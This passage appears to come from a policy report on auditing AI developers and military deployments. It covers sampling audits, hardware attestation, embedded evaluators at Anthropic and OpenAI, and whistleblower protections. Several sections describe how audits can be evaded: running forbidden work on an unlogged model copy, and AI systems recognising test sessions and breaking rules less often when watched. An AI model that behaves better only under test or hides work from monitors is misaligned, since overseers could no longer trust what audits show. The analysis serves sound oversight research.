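The calculation assumes that she recognises every breach she sees. If she recognises only a share *c* of them, her chance of finding one falls to 1 − (1 − *rc*)^*n*. At *c* = 0.1, the 30,000 sessions give her a 26% chance, and she would need about 300,000 to get back to 95%. If nothing in a session shows that the phone numbers in it belong to Americans, *c* is zero for that kind of breach, and she can't find one however many sessions she samples.

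Sampling cannot detect forbidden work that runs outside the logged system. An intelligence unit with a second copy of the model could send its lawful work through the logged copy and everything else through the other. The auditor could then read every session in the log without finding a breach.

An audited party may also behave better when it knows which sessions the auditor will check. deVadoss analysed this problem for AI systems that can recognise a test. Suppose a system normally breaks a rule in 2% of sessions, but recognises 90% of test sessions and commits 90% fewer breaches in those. The audit would then measure a breach rate of only 0.38%.

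deVadoss's remedy is to sample real traffic in secret. The auditor chooses the session numbers in advance and publishes a sealed commitment to them, such as a hash of the list combined with a random number. She reveals the list only after the sessions end. Users therefore can't behave well only in the sessions that will be checked, and the auditor can't change her selection after seeing the results. Someone independent must also judge the sampled sessions, because an operator that judged its own could pass them all. deVadoss tested his proposals only on synthetic data.

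### Six ways to check a state, applied to a developer

Baker and colleagues asked how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. Their working paper from the research organisation RAND, which had not yet gone through formal peer review, draws partly on 18 expert interviews. An inspector has to confirm that a state's declared computing took place as described and complied with the rules, and to rule out both undeclared work in known data centres and the existence of hidden ones.

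A violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, a careful violator will build the hidden data centre, and the overall chance of detection is about 20%.

The paper proposes six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could eventually cover all of these tasks. The last column below applies the layers to a single developer, which the paper does not do.

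| Layer | What it contributes | Condition in 2025 | Use in checking one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the models, code and data that a chip used | Basic versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them | Good, if the developer can't tamper with the hardware |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips, to compare with the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis | Possible in the developer's data centres, but expensive |
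| Power meters and other physical sensors | A check that chips did no more work than declared, with trusted computers re-running parts of it | Needs new methods, sensors and secure computers | Could reveal a large hidden training run, but not a small deployment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know about a violation | Could start with little preparation | Transfers directly |
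| Interviews with staff | Contradictions and slips | Could start with little preparation, but reliability is unclear | Transfers if staff have to attend |
| National intelligence | Evidence that the violator didn't agree to provide | States already gather it | Closed to private checkers, and awkward when the customer is the same state |

Baker and colleagues assume that a state could order its chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers to work together to deceive the inspector. Someone checking a single developer can often find an independent company to rely on. If the developer rents its servers, for example, the cloud host's billing records show how many chips it used and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such records and physical inspections as usable now, although the records don't cover machines that a developer or an army owns.

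The UK AI Security Institute has already used chip security features to check a developer. In a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy technology, it ran confidential safety evaluations on protected hardware. The hardware would run only a program both sides had agreed on, so each side could protect its secrets. This approach suits a cooperative developer that wants to prove something.

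The six layers work less well for a single military deployment, because Baker and colleagues designed them for work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. If power readings in a data centre with 10,000 chips are accurate to within 2%, a military model running on 100 of those chips would fall within the margin of error. A small deployment also needs few people, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues think that only chip security features and network taps might work at this scale, and neither is ready to withstand a determined state.

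### How ready the tools are

Engineers can already fingerprint a model's weights quickly on AI chips. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), hardware attestation of the result depends on a newer Intel technology that links the protected processor to the AI chips.

In September 2026 Ansari estimated that attestation of running models was two to three years from general use. The hardware exists, but none of the four suppliers he examined offers attestation through its standard interface for using a model. He did not examine Azure. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential computing for its models, but Ansari found nothing about it in the company's product documentation. He estimated that certificates tying each answer to a particular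 model and machine were five to ten years away.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious. It concludes that further research is needed on whether attestation could withstand a state with physical access to the machines. It also reports that Nvidia's protection did not yet work across several AI chips at once, and a large model usually needs several. That finding comes from a 2024 study and may be out of date, because Nvidia had said it would add support in a later generation.

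Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers usually can't fix flaws in AI chips after production, and they put the cost of replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $120 billion. Partly for this reason, they also propose separate monitoring devices, which inspectors could replace without replacing the chips.

Ansari rated 17 of his 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement tools inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, as the Department of War did with Claude Gov. He rated the other three, including attestation, only partly effective. These ratings are mostly his own judgments. A second rater checked the general readiness of seven tools, agreed with him on five and was more cautious about the other two. But the ratings are consistent with the key-extraction attack, which is easiest for whoever owns the machine.

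### What a perfect record would leave open

Even if all four tools worked perfectly, they would cover only the machines connected to them. A valid record from Cluster 7 doesn't rule out another copy of the model on Cluster 8. Searching for the copy by its fingerprint won't help if someone has changed even one weight.

Classified networks make it harder to get the evidence out. On an air-gapped system, someone has to carry the attestation reports and log hashes across the gap, and a security officer will want to inspect them first. Even a log without any prompts could reveal when an operation began, because the number of sessions would jump. The officer could reasonably hold such a log back for months, and an outsider couldn't distinguish that delay from an attempt to hide a breach.

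Protected hardware can help keep weights and prompts secret during an audit. The developer and the customer can agree on a test program, run it on the weights and logs inside a protected environment, and release only a pass or fail result. This works only for rules that a program can apply, such as a ban on using an unapproved version of the model. If a rule takes human judgment, somebody has to read the prompts.

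Proof of what ran also doesn't show why it was run or whether that was legal. Suppose two intelligence analysts each ask a model to map the same woman's contacts. One has a warrant. The other is her former spouse and doesn't have one. They use the same approved model on the same cluster, and their log entries differ only in the time and the account. The system could require a warrant number for every search, with a court signature to confirm that the warrant is real, but someone would still have to read the warrant to decide whether it covered the search.

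## What outside evaluators can see and publish

Someone has to go inside the developer to read a contract or question an engineer. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. So far these evaluators mainly study how models behave, and finding out who controls a deployment requires different evidence.

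### What an evaluator needs in order to judge control

An evaluator can test a model's behaviour by giving it prompts and studying the answers. These tests may show that the model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, but the evaluator needs evidence about the company to learn who could have stopped the model's release.

| What she needs | What it can show | Her likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
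| Decision records | Who proposed a release, who objected and who overruled them | She takes the written procedure for the real one |
| Private interviews | Whether staff followed the procedure, and what they kept out of the records | She hears only what managers are happy for her to hear |
| Lists of access rights | Who can launch, change or shut down a model | She assumes that only authorised people can |
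| Customer contracts | Which rights the developer kept and which it signed away | She confuses true inability with chosen inability |

She also needs the freedom to publish. If the developer can veto her report, readers can't tell a clean result from a suppressed one.

Outside evaluators have usually been limited in what they can see and publish. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements, and asks readers not to treat it as auditing. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before it was published.

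Even a skilled tester may not get to examine the version that customers use. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards worked, and the public had to rely on that statement.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

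Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. On 15 October the company announced that six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic's staff can share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the danger that a model pursues aims its makers didn't intend). Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

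Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason to. The six evaluators are also kept separate from the rest of METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six are doing.

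METR has more freedom than other evaluators to publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
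| Lowest | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Middle | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can dispute publicly | None named |
| Highest | Close to an employee's | Similar to the middle tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable review from SecureBio would carry less weight than one from METR, because readers won't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable review.

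The exclusion of customer data is the biggest obstacle to judging who controls deployment. If an intelligence agency uses Claude, its prompts are presumably customer data, so METR could not check whether the agency obeys the usage policy. Customer contracts are not on the list of exceptions, so METR might be able to read them unless Anthropic's lawyers treat them as privileged. The accounts in NDTV, Infobae and Clubic do not mention contracts, records of release decisions or an end date for the arrangement.

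### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November: Apollo Research and Transluce, research groups that test models for dangerous behaviour; Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings; and METR. The terms of the agreements differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Subject | Team and duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
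| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Not stated | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a later test of its monitoring systems | Not stated | Public reporting planned, detailed terms not stated |
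| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December | One report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |

In its headings, OpenAI also promises a way to resolve disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and time for responsible disclosure. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days after Altman's pledge the company had published seven principles for outside assessors, including one that gives it time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is sensible for a security hole, because an early report would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that an executive ignored an objection, since there is nothing to patch and the delay mostly protects the company's reputation.

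Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR's staff helped write the standard.

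Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model, but the ban on publishing results about such models leaves a large gap in its public report. If Transluce found that the model deceived its testers, it could not publish that finding. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would still learn of it, because Transluce will give the committee its complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee.

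This may be the most useful term in any of the agreements, because the committee can halt a release and an unredacted outside report gives it information that OpenAI's product teams did not prepare. The committee could still ignore the report, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Apollo must follow a stricter rule on interviews. It can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. (OpenAI calls this confirmation "attestation", but it doesn't involve signed records from hardware.) If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

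Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a training run continued for two days after a serious alert. Apollo can publish this if the logs confirm it. If the engineer is describing a conversation that nobody wrote down, OpenAI can decline to confirm it, and readers will learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but disputes about who overruled whom often depend on unrecorded conversations, so it would harm a study of control more than a study of model behaviour.

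OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may meet, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Other employees can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. An employee who fears for her job is unlikely to approach Apollo under that rule.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

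On 12 September Altman pledged to match Anthropic and give evaluators "employee-like access". The November agreements don't provide that access, and Transluce says what it has is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had dismissed, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise".

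OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims they are checking. They can also ask to meet employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. UA.News reports that the company agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable, but may withhold it for security, technical or intellectual property reasons.

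Narrow access can be enough to answer a narrow question. A team studying whether training rewards deception needs the training data and reward records more than it needs access to Slack. This is a reason to design the pilots narrowly, but Altman had promised something broader. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, welcomed the pilots and the choice of partners but concluded that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also noted that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

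The agreements look better than OpenAI's earlier practice. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that the two organisations couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Under the November terms, Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions.

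### The terms METR asked for

On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed terms of its own. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes its further request for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

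| METR's request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Private staff interviews | Staff may talk to METR as to a colleague, with three kinds of information excluded | Apollo meets approved staff; terms for METR not stated |
| An employee's access to code and infrastructure | Close to that of risk teams, without model architecture | Selected material for agreed questions |
| Timely publication | No veto; no deadline reported | OpenAI gets time to request redactions and fix problems |
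| Openness about limits and redactions | METR may dispute redactions publicly | Apollo and Transluce may explain their effects; terms for METR not stated |

Anthropic comes much closer to METR's terms. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR will set its own priorities and decide what to search for within the chosen training run, but the choice of run limits what it can find, since the study would not cover serious misbehaviour in a smaller one.

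Days before the October announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Another person, familiar with past dealings, said a main source of disputes was that the information a company considers its most valuable property can also be the evidence for a risk.

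Suppose a new architecture lets a model do much of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, and an outside evaluator concludes that the company's monitors would miss a dangerous plan. To explain why, she has to describe the architecture, which the company has a real commercial reason to keep secret. If the company redacts that description, her report contains the conclusion without the evidence. She can say that the redaction was unjustified, but readers still have to decide whether to trust her or the company, and her evaluation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

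Publication rights help in such a dispute because the evaluator has a reputation to lose. If METR calls a redaction unjustified and a leak later shows that it covered only trade secrets useful to rivals, few people will believe METR next time. A developer that redacts too much also risks its credibility if a later evaluator or a court sees the full text.

### Military use and the power to stop a release

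None of the published terms mentions a military contract or a classified deployment. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four assessors' announced work therefore covers OpenAI's claim that it can verify the Department of War's compliance with three red lines. At Anthropic, METR would probably not see the most useful evidence about military use, even if the six researchers had security clearance, because customer data is excluded.

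Some of this evidence does not have to be secret. An evaluator could plant breaches of each red line in an unclassified copy of OpenAI's system and publish the share that the classifiers caught, without seeing any military prompts. The test would not show what the Department does. If the Department agreed, the evaluator could also read the contract and confirm whether OpenAI is allowed to keep logs and cut off service.

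The published terms don't let any evaluator stop a release. METR could warn the public about an Anthropic model, and Transluce could warn the OpenAI committee that can halt a release. Either warning might prevent a release if it comes early enough. But Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, and the published terms do not require OpenAI to wait for their reports before it releases a model.

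Outside evaluators have no veto over releases, and there is an argument for keeping it that way. Evaluators with a veto would share responsibility for each release they allowed, and might become reluctant to admit later that they had missed something. They would also gain a new kind of influence over a company whose owners and customers did not choose them. Elected governments are better placed to hold that power, but they have mostly left the choice of evaluator to the companies.

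### Who chooses the auditor

METR's *Featured Research* says that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access and computing credits. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. This removes one obvious conflict of interest, but both still depend on an invitation, and a developer that dislikes a report can invite someone else next time. Mowshowitz thinks that Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down, which counts somewhat in its favour.

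AI companies still decide which outside evaluators to invite, even after six of them signed a White House accord on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). ITPro noted that OpenAI presents its pilots as support for its commitments under the accord, but OpenAI chose the assessors for those pilots itself. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so a company faces no legal penalty under it for an auditor's bad finding, and the board committee that receives the finding may have power only to advise.

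The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models on the EU market under the AI Act. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

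| Route | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Anthropic | METR takes no payment from developers | Publication, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's agreement with Transluce | OpenAI | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing | A redacted public report and a full one to the safety committee |
| White House accord | The developer, in OpenAI's case | Depends on the agreement with each assessor | No legal penalty |
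| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission, for experts it appoints | Required changes, withdrawal of the model or a fine |

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could examine the commercial version of a model that an army also uses, but it couldn't use the Act to inspect the army's own system. The Act also doesn't place anyone in a developer's offices, so the Commission may have to know what to ask for before it can find a problem.

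The same three questions apply to state audit rules, such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's auditor registry. A registry can keep out auditors who lack the necessary skills. But if the developer chooses and pays the auditor, one who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Requiring developers to commission audits also achieves little unless a regulator or court can act on a bad report, or the public can read it.

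A law could at least make reports easier to compare. AVERI, which former OpenAI head of policy research Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has defined four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If every report had to state its level, fewer readers would mistake a six-week review of selected tests for a full audit.

### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

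Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside the largest banks because a big bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. The same reasoning applies well to an AI developer, whose most capable models may be in use internally for months before customers hear about them.

Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, and the differences matter for control. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, who work for an authority that can order it to change its conduct. National banks in the United States do pay for their supervision, but the regulator sets the fee, so a bank can't reward a lenient examiner. METR has no such authority behind it. It does have the advantage of being able to tell the public what it found, while bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

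In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says large banks get whole teams of examiners and rotating staff, whereas six researchers will spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach supports his objection. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

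How much six people can cover depends on what they are looking for. They can't read millions of model outputs, but a company makes far fewer deployment decisions. In an invented example, a developer makes 2,000 such decisions a year, counting small updates and internal launches, and five of them bypassed the required approval. An evaluator needs three hours to trace a decision from proposal to server log. Six people working 40 hours a week for 17 weeks have 4,080 hours. If they spend half of that time on decisions, they can trace 680, or 34% of the total. Should they choose the decisions at random, their chance of finding at least one of the five is

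1 − (1 − 0.34)⁵ ≈ 0.87

A team of twelve would raise this to more than 99%. If only one decision bypassed approval, six people would have a 34% chance of finding it and twelve would have a 68% chance. A small team can therefore expose repeated evasion fairly reliably but is likely to miss a single case, which may be what matters in a military deployment.

These figures no longer hold if the developer chooses which decisions the evaluators see. If a company leaves the five out of the file, evaluators have no chance of finding them, however many people it admits. Krell wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. More people would help, but a complete list of decisions and the right to pick from it at random would probably help more in judging control.

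Small teams can find faults. The two researchers whom METR and Redwood sent to OpenAI in July found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks. If they had found none, that would have been much weaker evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was sound than their findings are that it had flaws.

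## Evidence from staff, records and government overseers

The engineer who carried out an unapproved launch knows about it, and so do the people who paid for the servers, while an outside evaluator has to search for it. Some of what these insiders know becomes public through leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries.

### Inspections and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways Congress can watch an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that help citizens and interest groups notice violations and complain, and it responds to their complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly preferred fire alarms, and that scholars who saw little patrolling had mistaken this preference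 for neglect of oversight. Legislators on patrol spend most of their time on conduct that bothers nobody, and they still miss violations outside their sample. Fire alarms leave most of the watching to citizens and interest groups.

Routine government testing of AI models would be a form of patrol oversight, in which officials check for problems without waiting for complaints. In September 2026, US senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary send auditors to test companies' products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan. The bill was unlikely to become law.

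Routine inspections are good at catching habits that leave records, such as engineers regularly skipping a sign-off, which may not upset anyone enough to complain. Reports from staff are better at exposing a rare, deliberate breach that someone has kept out of the records, such as a second copy of a model on an unlisted server. An inspector can sample the official logs for years without finding that copy, but the people who set it up know where it is and could report it.

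Alarms work best when the people harmed know about the harm. A farmer knows when an agency has refused his subsidy, but a woman is unlikely to know that an intelligence unit has fed her phone records into a model, so someone who works on the system has to raise the alarm. A secret project is therefore hard to catch by either method when it is run by a small unit that approves of it.

### Who would know, and what keeps them quiet

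Suppose a chief executive orders the government unit to withdraw a model on Monday, but the unit keeps it running until Friday. The engineers on call would see requests still arriving. Finance staff would see the computing charges at the end of the month, and someone at the cloud host could see that the account was still in use. But if the model runs on a classified network, only a few people with security clearances may know that it is still running.

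Employment contracts usually forbid staff to reveal company secrets, and OpenAI's terms for departing staff once also included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo told The New York Times about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, which he might not have done had he signed.

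A security clearance restricts staff even more. An engineer who tells a journalist or METR a classified fact may be committing a crime, and she would lose her job if she lost her clearance. She can report it to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee through set procedures. But she can't tell her company's directors unless they have the clearance and a need to know, so a safety committee with the power to halt a release may not be allowed to hear the reasons for halting it.

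### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and a unit that ignores its chief executive hasn't necessarily broken any law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap for developers of the most advanced models. It forbids them to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too high.

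SB 53 also protects employees who report that a developer has broken the act itself, however small the danger. This protection may be more useful for questions of control, because the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer's framework requires a review before every internal launch and a unit skips one, an employee can report a breach of the law. Employees have much less to report when the framework is vague, so a developer narrows their protection by leaving out firm commitments.

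The law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out a salesman or an accountant in the government unit. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so an employee worried about a legal military use would need some other protection.

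An older federal law may help. It protects defence contractors' staff who report a substantial danger to public safety, or a breach of law connected with a contract, to an inspector general or a member of Congress. But it excludes much intelligence work and may not cover most of the Department of War's AI deals, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House passed its version of that bill, but a Senate vote to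 begin debate failed in July. Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower act by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Congress could also weaken what California has done. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level, according to the office of its co-author Lori Trahan (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November, Trahan was reworking the bill to override only less stringent state laws, according to a Politico report (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

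### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or alignment.

The Journal's later investigation, which the Hindustan Times published in India as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear in Signal chats. The chats were with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, whom METR had also contracted to help study the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI dismissed the researchers a week later.

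In its public statements, OpenAI referred to work with an unnamed external evaluation organisation and said the violations went beyond that work. It did not go as far as accusing the fired employees of leaking secrets to the organisation, which Korbak identified as METR. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR study and says the company told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

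| Point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | All three broke clear policies more than once | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside |
| Signal | The company had not approved it, but it was not the only reason | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice |
| Outside contacts | The three mishandled information outside company procedures | They acted within their mandate, and board members and senior executives knew |
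| An executive's email | Wang's access was not itself a problem | Wang says OpenAI gave it as the reason, though she had asked to lose the access |
| Motive | Not their safety concerns | The stated reasons were a pretext |

In an open letter described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers claim that executives and board members knew. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to The Information, which had published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model.

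Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an investigation and that their use of Signal played some part. The public record doesn't establish what they shared, whether it was confidential or why OpenAI really dismissed them. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Thezvi accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for saying little. The company said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include keeping its promise to admit outside assessors, but it would have had reason to say so even if it disagreed.

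Documents could settle some of this. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. If the authorisation was in writing, OpenAI should still have it. The Signal messages would have been better evidence of what the two shared, but any that disappeared can't be used to clear the researchers or support the charge.

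*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to be fast to meet release dates. The lawmakers say OpenAI didn't mention those warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier congressional letter.

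Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissal, because staff can't tell which conduct was unacceptable. The researchers asked the company to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. Such rules would be a small burden on OpenAI and would make it easier to judge whether a later dismissal was justified.

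### Which records are hardest to stage

A record is hard to stage if several people would have to cooperate in faking it, or if its author didn't expect an outsider to read it. The table starts with the records that are hardest to stage.

| Record | What makes it hard to stage | How it can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and access logs from the time | People wrote the emails before the dispute, and machines made the logs automatically | Logs omit unrecorded use, and a careful executive may write emails with a judge in mind |
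| Signed contracts and amendments | Each party holds a copy | They show what the parties agreed, not what they did, and a later amendment may replace them |
| Invoices | They should match payments in another company's accounts | They show how much computing a customer bought, but seldom what it was for |
| Sworn statements | Lying under oath is a crime | Lawyers often draft them after the dispute has begun |
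| Press statements | Little, beyond the company's reputation | They can be accurate and leave out the main fact |

The order of reliability can change depending on who holds the record. A log that only the suspected unit controls may be less trustworthy than an invoice from the unit's cloud host. A sworn statement that hurts the person making it can be better evidence than a friendly email.

The records are also more useful together. To test whether a unit stopped a model on Monday, an investigator could compare the emailed order to stop it, the last request in the server log and that week's charges on the host's invoice. If the charges didn't fall, she would have reason to question the unit, although the machines may have been doing other work.

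Outsiders rarely get a developer's internal records unless someone sues. In a civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, including about their emails. A court can punish a party that destroys evidence. But much of the material stays sealed, and the lawyers choose which parts to show the judge.

OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) in the case, *Musk v. OpenAI*, about Sam Altman's dismissal two years earlier. Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo against Altman for the independent directors. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. Most of the memo's screenshots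 came from one executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the other people involved.

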